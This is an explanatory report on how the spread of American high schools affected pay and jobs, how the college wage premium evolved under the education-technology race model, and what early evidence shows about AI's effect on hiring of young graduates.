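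Doxey and colleagues calculate that high schools account for 30 per cent of the rise in employment among women in their twenties between 1870 and 1930, but this figure is less secure than the others. The share of women aged 20 to 28 in the labour force rose by 17 points over the period, while the share of white people outside the cities who lived near a high school rose by 55 points. Multiplying 55 per cent by the average effect on employment of 4.9 points gives 2.7 points, or 16 per cent of the 17-point rise. Doxey and colleagues reach 30 per cent by assuming that the effect grew in step with attendance, to 9.4 points.

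That assumption implies about 94 extra working women for every 100 extra girls in school, which is too many to take literally. The census measure of attendance may explain this, because it counted even a brief spell in any kind of school. A girl who moved from a few weeks of lessons to a full high school course would not have changed the figure.

All these estimates come from towns that opened their first high school before 1909, and half of these towns had one by about 1885. The estimates leave out the largest cities and towns that opened one later. Attendance in the towns studied kept growing through the 1910s and 1920s, so the study captures some of the large rise in enrolment but does not measure it directly.

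### Children who gained less

High schools were free, but they raised attendance most among children from better-off families. Doxey and colleagues find that a new high school raised attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points among boys whose fathers had better-paid occupations, and by about 3 points among boys whose fathers had worse-paid ones. They find the same pattern for girls. The later gains in employment and occupation were also larger for children from richer homes, especially for women.

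They give two likely reasons. A poor family lost more when a teenager stopped earning, and a child who had left elementary school early was not ready for high school, whatever it cost. They estimate that the spread of high schools widened the attendance gap between children of better-paid and worse-paid fathers by about 2.5 points.

Doxey and colleagues find that new high schools had no effect on Black children's attendance and no clear effect on their later work. White attendance rose, and they estimate that the gap between Black and white attendance widened by about 3 points. Most Black children lived in the South, where few high schools would admit them, and many had no adequate elementary school to prepare them for one. The result is an average over all Black children living near a new high school, most of whom could not enter it, so it is weak evidence about the few who did attend.

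### The Rosenwald schools

A separate building programme shows what happened when Black children in the South did get better schools. It began in 1913, when Booker T. Washington, head of the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, persuaded the Chicago businessman Julius Rosenwald to pay for six pilot schools. By 1932 Rosenwald's fund had helped build nearly 5,000 schools in 15 southern states, with room for about a third of the rural South's Black school-age children, according to *Black Economic Progress in the Jim Crow South*.

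The fund covered only about a fifth of the cost. Local Black residents gave slightly more than that, on top of their taxes, and public authorities paid about half. Most of the buildings were elementary schools with one or two classrooms, but children who finished elementary school could go on to high school.

*The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement* (Aaronson and Mazumder, 2011) found that the schools raised attendance, literacy, years of schooling and cognitive test scores, and led more people to move north. The gains were largest in the most disadvantaged counties. Aaronson told KCUR, a public radio station in Kansas City, that the gap in completed schooling between Black and white children fell from about three years to less than one between the world wars. The Rosenwald schools account for a sizable part of the progress rural Black southerners made.

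Better jobs did not follow to the same extent. *Black Economic Progress in the Jim Crow South* follows about 49,000 Black men and women from their rural homes in 1920 to the 1940 census, and compares counties with more and fewer places in Rosenwald schools. For people born between 1910 and 1914, having enough places for every child would have added about 0.9 years of schooling for men and 0.8 for women, and raised the share finishing high school by 6 percentage points for men and 8 for women. The average child born in 1914 had only about a fifth of that access, so the actual gains were much smaller.

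Women who grew up near the schools were more likely to work, and almost all of their gains in better jobs were in teaching. Men's occupations improved little overall, though some men who moved to cities found better work. Neither men nor women made significant gains in clerical, sales or skilled craft jobs, even though more of them had finished high school. In a 1940 federal survey, nearly half of the firms had a stated or unstated policy against hiring Black clerical workers.

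The estimates of extra schooling are uncertain because they shrink and lose statistical significance when the comparison is limited to older and younger children in the same county. People in the study were also still in their twenties in 1940, and some may have found better jobs during or after the war. Even so, high schools had led many white women into office work, while Black women with the same diploma mostly could not get those jobs.

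### Did high schools teach skills or sort people?

Employers might pay high school graduates more without believing that they had learned anything useful. Finishing school shows that a person can turn up on time and pass exams, and employers may simply want people like that. Economists call this signalling. The graduate benefits equally from the extra pay whether or not school taught useful skills, but the difference matters a great deal to a town or country. If a diploma is only a signal, more schooling changes who gets hired as a clerk without making clerks better at their work.

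Iowa's farmers are some of the best evidence against the idea that high school raised earnings only by signalling ability to employers. Nearly all farmers worked for themselves, yet those who had been to high school still earned more. Education could help them directly. Goldin and Katz cite a study of two Iowa communities in which farmers with a high school or college education were the first to plant hybrid corn.

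Doxey and colleagues test for signalling by looking at three groups who lived near a new high school but did not attend it: the parents of the new pupils, people who grew up three to five miles from the school, and Black children. If graduates had merely taken jobs from others, these groups should have done worse, but none suffered large losses. Women who grew up three to five miles away were, if anything, slightly more likely to be working in their thirties than women from further away.

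This test is weaker because many graduates left. If a young woman from a small town in Ohio took a typing job in Cleveland, the person she displaced probably lived in Cleveland, and a comparison of small towns would miss that person. The result for Black workers is also hard to interpret, since they were already mostly shut out of the jobs in question.

Test scores rose among children with access to Rosenwald schools, which shows that those schools did teach something, though mostly at the elementary level. High schools probably gave people skills that were useful at work. No one has measured how much of the 11 per cent came from those skills and how much from the diploma.

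### A falling premium and widening gaps

High school graduates earned a smaller premium as they became more common. *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education during the Great Transformation* (Goldin 1998) compares the pay of male office staff, including managers, with that of male production workers in manufacturing. The office staff earned 2.39 times as much in the early 1890s and 1.66 times as much in 1939, a fall of about 31 per cent in the ratio. For ordinary male clerks alone, the ratio fell from 1.7 to about 1.1.

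Most of the fall came during the First World War, when factories were short of labour and raised the pay of less skilled workers. Labourers' pay rose from 50 to 58 per cent of skilled factory workers' pay between 1914 and 1919, then went back to 51 per cent by 1926, but clerks never recovered their old lead. Goldin attributes this to the high schools, which were by then turning out far more people who could do clerical work. In *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups*, she and Katz estimate that the supply of high school graduates relative to other workers grew by 16 per cent between 1890 and 1910, by 40 per cent in the 1910s and by 50 per cent in the 1920s.

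Other causes seem to have mattered less. New office machines might have let employers hire less able clerks, but typists' relative pay fell too, and they used much the same machine in 1925 as in 1895. Immigration limits in the 1920s made unskilled workers scarcer, but there were already so many factory workers that the effect was small. Employers were also hiring many more clerks, whose share of jobs outside farming rose from under 5 per cent in 1900 to 11 per cent in 1920.

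Goldin's figure is a ratio of pay between kinds of job. It probably overstates the fall in the return to schooling, because production workers were staying in school longer and the education gap between the two groups shrank from about four years to three. For a more direct measure, Goldin and Katz compared their Iowa results with the 1940 census. Among men outside farming who worked all year, the return to a year of schooling of any kind fell by 2 to 2.5 percentage points between 1915 and 1940.

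Even that result depends on leaving out people who were unemployed for part of the year. Unemployment was 17 per cent in 1939, and educated workers were much less likely to lose their jobs. When the unemployed are included, schooling paid better in 1939 than in 1914. Goldin and Katz reasonably prefer to leave them out because the Depression was exceptional, but a teenager deciding whether to stay in school in 1935 would have cared a good deal about the risk of losing a job.

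Goldin and Katz cite a review of almost 30 studies of intelligence tests, which found that high school students' average scores rose between 1917 and 1942. This is evidence against the idea that the premium fell because high schools began to admit weaker pupils.

A falling premium narrowed the pay gap between office and factory workers. Doxey and colleagues nevertheless find that high schools widened gaps between richer and poorer children and between white and Black children. Both can be true, because the gap between two groups depends on how many people in each group graduate as well as on how much a diploma pays. If everyone with a diploma earns the same premium, then

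gap in average pay between the groups = difference in graduation rates × premium.

High school can account for a growing pay gap between two groups even as the premium for finishing it falls. Suppose that 10 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another finish high school, and that the premium is 87 log points, as Goldin's ratio implies for the early 1890s. High school then accounts for a gap of about 7 log points between the groups' average pay. If the graduation rates rise to 50 and 10 per cent while the premium falls to 50 log points, its level in 1939, the gap grows to 20 log points. These graduation rates are invented, but the real ones also diverged wherever a town opened a high school to white children only.

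The two findings also come from different kinds of comparison. Doxey and colleagues compare neighbouring places, so they cannot detect a nationwide fall in clerks' pay, which would affect both places alike. The gaps they find are mainly in school attendance and type of work, because they had little direct information on earnings. The formula understates the pay gap in one respect, because it gives both groups the same premium, while a Black graduate whom no office would hire earned less from a diploma than a white graduate did.

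## Did schooling keep pace with technology, and does that account still hold?

Goldin and Katz attribute both the fall in the high school premium before 1940 and the rise in the college premium after 1980 to the same race between education and technology. Economists express that race in a short formula, which they can also use to estimate roughly how much extra schooling it would take to narrow a pay gap.

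### The formula

Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, divide workers into two groups. College workers are graduates plus half of the people with some college education, and high school workers are everybody else. The formula is:

log skill premium = (1/s) × (D − log of relative supply)

The skill premium here is the college wage divided by the high school wage. Relative supply is the amount of college labour divided by the amount of high school labour. D, the demand shift, is how much employers want college labour relative to high school labour at given wages. It rises if, for example, an insurance company buys a computer system and replaces its filing clerks with analysts.

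The remaining term, s, is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which employers raise their ratio of college to high school workers when the relative wage of college workers falls by 1 per cent. If the two groups could do each other's jobs equally well, s would be infinite and extra schooling would have no effect on the premium. When s is low, a shortage of graduates raises their pay a lot.

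The formula follows from two assumptions. One is that the economy's output is

Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where S and U are the quantities of college and high school labour, a and b are how productive each kind is, α is the share of work that goes to college workers, and ρ equals 1 − 1/s. The other assumption is that employers pay each group what its last hour of work adds to output. Dividing one group's pay by the other's and taking logs gives the formula, with

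D = s × log(α/(1 − α)) + (s − 1) × log(a/b)

Technology can therefore raise D by moving work to graduates (a higher α) or by making graduates more productive (a higher a). Higher productivity raises their relative pay only if s is above 1. If s is below 1, employers could get the graduate work they wanted from fewer graduates, and the premium would fall.

Because s can't be observed directly, Autor and his co-authors estimate it by comparing the college premium with relative supply at 59 dates: 1914, 1939, 1949, 1959 and every year from 1963 to 2017. They assume that demand grew along a smooth trend that changed pace in 1959 and 1992, and measure how far the premium departed from that trend when supply grew unusually fast or slowly. A 10 per cent increase in relative supply was associated with a premium about 6 per cent lower, which implies that s is about 1.62. Most other estimates lie between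 1 and 2.5. The early evidence is thin because there are only four observations before 1963 and the supply figures for 1914 to 1939 reflect changes in Iowa alone.

Nobody can observe D either. Once economists have an estimate of s, they set D to whatever makes the two sides of the formula equal. D therefore includes the effect of anything apart from supply that changes relative pay, such as a cut in the minimum wage, and that effect can be mistaken for the effect of technology.

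Suppose that s = 1.6 and college workers start out earning 50 per cent more than high school workers. If demand and relative supply both grow by 4 per cent a year, the premium stays constant. If supply growth then slows to 2 per cent, the premium rises by (4 − 2)/1.6 = 1.25 log points a year. (A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, and is close to 1 per cent for small changes.) After twenty years the premium is 25 log points higher, and college workers earn about 93 per cent more than high school workers. The premium rises because the relative supply of college workers grows more slowly, even though technology advances no faster than before.

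### Supply and demand since 1914

The actual figures for 1979 to 1999 are very close to that example. Autor and colleagues calculate these average changes, in log points a year:

| Period | Relative demand | Relative supply | College premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 1.66 | 2.57 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 1.80 | 2.63 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.63 | 3.51 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 4.21 | 2.28 | 1.19 |
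| 1999–2017 | 2.28 | 1.96 | 0.20 |

Pay gaps had been widening for most of a century before 1914. Records of what US Army forts paid civilian workers, along with later sources, show clerks' pay rising relative to that of craftsmen and labourers from the 1820s onwards.

Katz attributes the narrowing of pay gaps between 1910 and 1950 to falling returns to education. He judges that demand for high school graduates rose about as fast before the Second World War as demand for college workers did after it, but the supply of high school graduates rose even faster.

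The 1940s fit the account less well. In one version of their estimates, Autor and his co-authors find that the college premium in 1949 was about 14 log points lower than supply and the trend in demand would imply. They think the likely reasons were strong unions, tight labour markets and government pressure on wages. So factors other than the high schools contributed a good deal to narrowing pay gaps, and anyone who cites the period as a precedent for AI should allow for them.

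Growth in schooling then slowed. Americans born in 1951 averaged 13.2 years of schooling by age 30, almost six years more than those born in 1876, but those born in 1966 had hardly any more than those born in 1951. People born between 1951 and 1966 reached the usual age for finishing college between 1973 and 1988, so employers felt the slowdown at about the time the premium began to rise sharply.

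Autor and his co-authors compare 1939–1979 with 1979–2017. The premium fell by 0.22 log points a year in the first period and rose by 0.72 in the second, a change of 0.94. Growth in relative supply slowed by the same amount, from 3.07 to 2.13 log points a year. Dividing that slowdown by the elasticity of substitution, 1.62, gives 0.58, so slower supply growth accounts for 62 per cent of the change in the premium's growth. In his 2025 update, Katz puts the share at three quarters and attributes the rest to faster growth in demand.

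These shares depend heavily on s. Because the two changes in the 2020 figures happen to be the same size, the share due to supply is 1/s. That share is 100 per cent if s is 1 and 40 per cent if s is 2.5, and both values of s are within the usual range.

Still, the formula suggests that schooling could have made a large difference. If relative supply had kept growing after 1979 as fast as it had in the previous twenty years, and demand had risen as it did, the premium would have gone up by about 9 log points by 1999 instead of 24.

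Canada provides some support for the account from outside the American data on which economists built it. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, told the 2025 Jackson Hole meeting that Canada has cheaper post-secondary education than the United States, more people who take it, a lower college wage premium and less inequality. According to the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, Katz replied that technology had changed the demand for college workers in much the same way in both countries, but Canada kept expanding education and did not see the same growth in inequality. He added that other countries without an American-style slowdown in education growth also had much smaller increases in inequality from the 1980s to the 2000s. This evidence is limited because Katz was giving a spoken answer and countries differ in many other ways.

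### Why the account fits less well since 2000

The college premium has hardly moved this century. A worker with a college degree earned about 39 per cent more than one with a high school diploma in 1980 and 79 per cent more in 2000, writes McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, and the gap was slightly smaller in 2023 than in 2000. (Autor and his co-authors get a higher figure, equivalent to 96 per cent in 2017, because they include people with postgraduate degrees.)

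The college premium levelled off because growth in demand for graduates fell by almost half, from 4.21 to 2.28 log points a year. Faster growth in supply doesn't explain it, since relative supply grew more slowly after 1999 than before. Autor and colleagues call the slowdown in demand puzzling because it began in the early 1990s, when computers were spreading through offices.

Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, fitted a version of the formula to data for 1961 to 1996, with separate groups for age and sex, and extended it to 2023. By 2023 it overpredicted the premium by about 25 log points. When they fitted the same version to data from 1997 onwards, the trend in demand was only about a quarter as steep, and s had risen from about 2.5 to about 6. Employers had apparently become much more willing to hire high school workers in place of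 graduates. Online job adverts are consistent with this. According to McKay, in 2010 there were 1.2 adverts requiring a degree for every one that did not, and in 2020 there were 0.6.

If s is 6, a big expansion of college would narrow the pay gap much less than it would have in 1980. Even if demand for graduates grew two percentage points a year faster than supply, the premium would rise by only a third of a log point a year, or less than 7 log points in twenty years. The estimate of 6 is shaky, because a rise in s and a slowdown in demand both flatten the premium, and 27 years is not much data for telling them apart. Bengali and colleagues count both as changes in demand, and conclude that demand explains most of the stagnation in the premium and the growing number of graduates explains a smaller part.

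College graduates still earned over 70 per cent more than people with a high school diploma in 2023. But the price of a year at a four-year college, including room and board, rose by 40 per cent between 2000–01 and 2022–23, so a flat earnings premium leaves students with a smaller net gain than before.

Another problem for the account is that education now explains less of the growth in wage inequality. Autor and colleagues measured this by recalculating wages in one year using another year's returns to schooling, then checking how much of the increase in inequality this reproduced. Changing returns to education accounted for 75 per cent of the increase between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 per cent between 2000 and 2017. Katz puts the figure at 33 per cent for 2000 to 2023.

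Most of the recent growth in inequality has been among people with the same level of education, especially graduates. Between 2000 and 2017, inequality barely changed among workers who had not been to college. Inequality among graduates grew partly because postgraduate study became much more valuable. An extra year of it was associated with 6.7 log points more pay in 1980 and 17.6 in 2017, while the figure for a year of college rose from about 7.6 to 14.1.

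Sending more people to college can narrow the wage gap between graduates and everyone else, but not obviously the gap between a software architect and a graduate who manages a shop. Katz told the Jackson Hole meeting that the United States had expanded college "on the cheap", mostly at less selective institutions. According to the Kansas City Fed transcript, he said the number of places at elite state universities and private colleges had stayed about the same for 30 or 40 years. Wages at the bottom of the college group have started to fall, while a student who only just gets into a state research university still gains a great deal. If that is right, policymakers planning a new public investment should focus more on the kind of college places it creates than on the total number of degrees.

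The formula has also predicted the premium poorly since the pandemic, as Katz shows. He tentatively lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible causes. About 40 per cent of college workers kept working remotely, compared with under 10 per cent of high school workers. Graduates who can work from home might accept smaller pay rises, which would lower the premium even if employers wanted them as much as before.

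Researchers disagree on whether the college wage premium has risen or fallen. Bengali and colleagues find a slight increase between the pandemic and 2023. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín find a fall of about 5 log points between 2022 and 2026, and infer that relative demand for college workers has shrunk, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). The two groups use different pay data. The Census Bureau also changed how it records the pay of top earners in April 2023. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) warns that this can inflate the measured premium in occupations exposed to AI, so the change could hide a fall in the premium but would not create one.

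### Automation of routine tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo base their model on tasks, whereas the formula starts from levels of education. In the model, each industry divides its tasks among machines and different groups of workers. When automation lets machines take over some tasks, the groups who used to do them lose pay relative to others. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to relative wage declines among groups who specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

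Katz's three quarters and Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure could both be right, because they measure different things. Katz's is a share of the change in the premium's growth rate between two periods, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's is a share of all the wage changes among many groups of workers within one period. If machines replaced mostly high school workers, D would rise in the formula, and slower growth in the number of graduates would have made the effect of that rise on the premium larger.

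Bengali and colleagues show that the real earnings of men with only a high school diploma have mostly drifted down since 1980. The simple formula handles this decline badly. If technology only made college graduates more productive, the model behind the formula implies that high school workers' pay would rise too, though by less. Automation can explain the decline, since machines taking over these men's work would lower their pay.

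If automation is the main cause, more schooling helps to the extent that it moves people into work machines don't do. That was a fairly safe plan when machines did routine tasks, because college prepared people for other work, but it is less safe if nobody knows which tasks machines will take over next. Schooling for the young also doesn't help a 50-year-old machinist who has already lost their job.

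This kind of automation may not raise much money for schools either. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in a 2021 working paper that large changes in inequality can occur alongside modest gains in productivity. Katz said in the Kansas City Fed discussion that the worst case for AI would be technology only slightly better and cheaper than the workers it displaces, because it would take away their jobs without creating many new ones.

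### The minimum wage and unions

Between 1979 and 1989, inflation cut the real value of the American minimum wage by 27 per cent. In *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, Vogel (2023) adds the minimum wage to the usual formula and estimates that the fall raised the college premium by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent, about a third of the decade's increase. Slower growth in the supply of graduates accounts for about half.

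That effect is surprisingly large, since few people earn exactly the minimum wage. Vogel argues that people often start at the minimum after being out of work, then move up through a series of jobs, each time bargaining from their previous pay. A lower minimum therefore holds down their pay for years, even in jobs that pay well above it. Vogel compares states that changed their minimum wages by different amounts and finds that the effect on the premium is small in the first year and about three times as large later.

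The real minimum wage rose again after the 1980s, which may explain why demand for graduates appears to have slowed. When Vogel includes the minimum wage, the slowdown becomes much smaller or disappears. Bengali and her co-authors left it out of their model, so they may have counted some of the effect of higher pay for low-wage workers as weaker demand for graduates.

Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney had earlier concluded that the minimum wage made little difference to the account. Vogel replies that their data support his result unless one assumes that demand followed a cubic curve. The state comparisons also make the result harder to dismiss as an accident of the national trend. But in the summary of the version published in 2025, Vogel is more cautious, writing only that minimum wages "play a role" in the college premium.

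Unions probably mattered too, though economists disagree about how much. Autor and colleagues suggest that union wage gains helped lower the premium in the late 1970s. They also accept that the decline of unions may explain some of the later rise they attribute to demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the decline of unions played no major role in the growth of wage inequality.

There is a good argument that institutions alone cannot explain the growing pay gap between graduates and high school workers. If weaker unions and a lower minimum wage had just made high school workers cheaper, employers should have hired more of them and fewer graduates. Instead, firms and industries shifted towards graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which suggests that employers needed graduates more.

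Raising the minimum wage can therefore close some of the pay gap without anybody going back to school. A legislature can pass an increase in one session, and Vogel estimates that most of the effect on the premium arrives within years, whereas the high school movement took a generation. But a higher minimum wage does not improve anyone's skills, and it offers little to an accountant whose work has disappeared.

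### Social skills and the age of a technology

The formula treats everyone with the same education as having the same skills, which has become less realistic. Katz notes that demand for analytical skills slowed in the 2000s while demand for people who combine them with social skills rose, citing a 2017 study by the economist David Deming. More years of the same lessons would not meet that demand. Schools would have to teach people to negotiate, explain things to customers and work in teams, and it is less obvious how to teach those skills than how to teach typing.

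A newer explanation for the flat premium is that technologies need fewer graduates as they get older. Employers want highly educated people to work with a new technology, but other workers can take over once it is familiar. The newest technologies have about 1.0 to 1.2 job openings for college workers for every opening for other workers, compared with about 0.2 for technologies 70 or 80 years old, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*.

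Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, built this pattern into a model of the economy. New technologies appeared faster from the 1970s, and the pace tapered off in the 2000s. In the model, this change in pace is enough to raise the college premium by 32 per cent, and the rise begins to reverse in the 2010s.

On this account, a surge in demand for graduates is temporary, and its length depends on how long new technologies keep arriving. The high schools had time to respond because demand for clerks and skilled factory workers lasted for decades. If a country took thirty years to expand college in response to a shorter surge, employers could already have learned to manage with fewer graduates by the time it finished.

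## What has AI done so far to the demand for educated workers?

American employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, while experienced workers in the same jobs have fared well. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused, and any effect it has had is hard to separate from other changes. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand for college graduates had already been growing slowly for about thirty years, the pandemic had recently disrupted office work, and interest rates had been rising since March.

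### Graduates' jobs and pay in 2026

The unemployment rate among recent American graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, was 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*). But the share of employed graduates in jobs that do not usually require a degree edged up to 42.5 per cent, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report on the bank's quarterly update. That share was 41.5 per cent in the first quarter, according to Quartz (2026).

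Unemployment among recent graduates rose from 3.6 per cent in March 2019 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026, when the rate for all workers was about 4.2 per cent. Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker, but they lost that advantage in early 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT's release (Olson, 2026, *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*).

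Figures for the college premium are less recent and less certain. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate that it has fallen by about 5 log points since 2022. A fall of that size from a premium of 75 per cent would still leave graduates earning about 66 per cent more than people with only a high school diploma.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on the class of 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it. The group's unemployment rate in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high, and it had not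 risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

This is the most recent test, but it could miss some effects of AI. Three of the four comparison summers came after ChatGPT's release, so a gradual effect would be hard to see. The test also counts graduates as employed whatever job they have, including someone who trained as a programmer and works in a café.

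### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied particular occupations using records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or help with. Software development and customer service are highly exposed. So are bookkeeping and filing, which were among the jobs that high schools prepared people for a century ago.

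Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

The newsletter Work Shift compares this 19 per cent with 13 per cent a year earlier, which overstates how fast the gap has grown. The 13 per cent came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, while the 19 per cent comes from a simpler measure. The gap in July 2025 was 15 per cent on that simpler measure.

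Older workers had no such gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. The sample shows no sign of mass job losses, since total employment rose by 6 per cent and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4 per cent. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them. Young people who already had jobs left or lost them less often than before, in both exposed and less exposed work.

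Employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, at about the same base pay. Between the wars, by contrast, they hired more clerks as clerks' relative pay fell. Today's pattern looks more like weak demand in a market where wages adjust slowly, though base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) cites research finding that, since ChatGPT's release, applicants for more exposed occupations have sent more applications and received fewer positive replies, which also suggests weak demand. But AI makes applications easier to write, so the extra ones may not mean that more people want these jobs.

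How people use AI seems to matter too. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use is associated with a fall in employment of about 10 per cent for 22- to 25-year-olds and almost no change for workers over 50.

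### Doubts about the cause

In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. One reason is that their estimate depends on which other factors they control for. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms with records going back to 2018.

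| Allowing for | Aged 22–25 | Aged 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | +1.4 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and the last estimate for young workers is not statistically significant. AI's effects are hard to separate from other changes affecting graduates because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 per cent of workers have degrees. *Practice Makes Perfect* has the same problem, because it compares a group that includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers with one that includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters. Anything else that reduced hiring of young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI in such a comparison.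 Disrupted schooling during the pandemic is one possible cause.

On the other hand, adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. If AI is best at the kind of work people learn in college, it would affect graduate jobs most. The true effect could be between the two estimates or outside them.

Grouping occupations by the share of workers with degrees does not settle this. Where more than 70 per cent have degrees, employment has fallen overall, and the fall differs little with exposure to AI. Where fewer than 30 per cent do, the most exposed occupations have shrunk and the least exposed have grown. The contrast one would expect from AI is therefore clearer in jobs that do not need a degree.

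The gap also began to change before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss returned them to their 2018–19 level by November 2022. The end of the pandemic boom can explain those 13 points, but not the 17 lost since.

ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy either. In the large, official American Community Survey, the gap that opened for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, which could be chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. But in education, health and public administration, the official survey shows employment in exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights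 its survey may explain some of the difference, but the 19 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the country as a whole.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research that found declines among young workers in occupations exposed to AI in both Sweden and the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded in 2026 that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

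### Workers and firms that use AI

A high exposure score means that AI could do some of an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared workers and workplaces in Denmark that used AI chatbots with similar ones that did not. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

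Two years after ChatGPT's release, one study found no effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used chatbots every day. Its estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. But in workplaces that supported chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job.

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is a serious problem for the AI explanation because it suggests that something else could have caused the same pattern in the United States. But the comparison would miss some effects of AI. A firm without chatbots might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI soon or is losing customers to firms that already do.

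American evidence points the other way. *Execution and Evaluation* looks at firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into their work. It reports that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, because they hired more slowly. Senior employment did not fall. These firms probably planned bigger changes than firms that let staff use a chatbot, and they may also differ in other ways, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic.

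The lack of an effect in Denmark in 2024 is weak evidence about 2026. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 mostly drafted text, answered questions and suggested code, while the AI systems of late 2026 can carry out long software tasks on their own. Capabilities were changing quickly even during the Danish study. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite software engineering benchmarks on which AI scores rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. Even where Danish employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, only 28 per cent of workers used them daily. Employers also need time to decide that they can manage with fewer recruits.

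The limits of early AI also cast doubt on part of the American result. In the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations had reached about 13 points by 2024 and roughly 20 by mid-2026. If chatbots could not yet do most of these jobs, they probably did not cause most of the early decline, unless employers were acting on what they expected AI to do later. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, says that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. AI more plausibly caused some of the recent widening.

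More capable AI does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

### AI, slow hiring or a longer decline

American employers have been hiring less since 2022, and workers have been leaving or losing their jobs less often. This is hardest on people looking for their first job. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *Class of 2026* that slow hiring is a key cause of young graduates' difficulties, and that AI is not to blame because hiring is low across industries. It adds that the information sector, which many people expect AI to affect, employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates. But industry figures are a poor test of AI's effect, because every industry has occupations exposed to AI. Hospitals, for example, employ bookkeepers and software developers.

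A general slowdown could also hit exposed occupations harder. These jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, when they enter the age group in the ADP comparison. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

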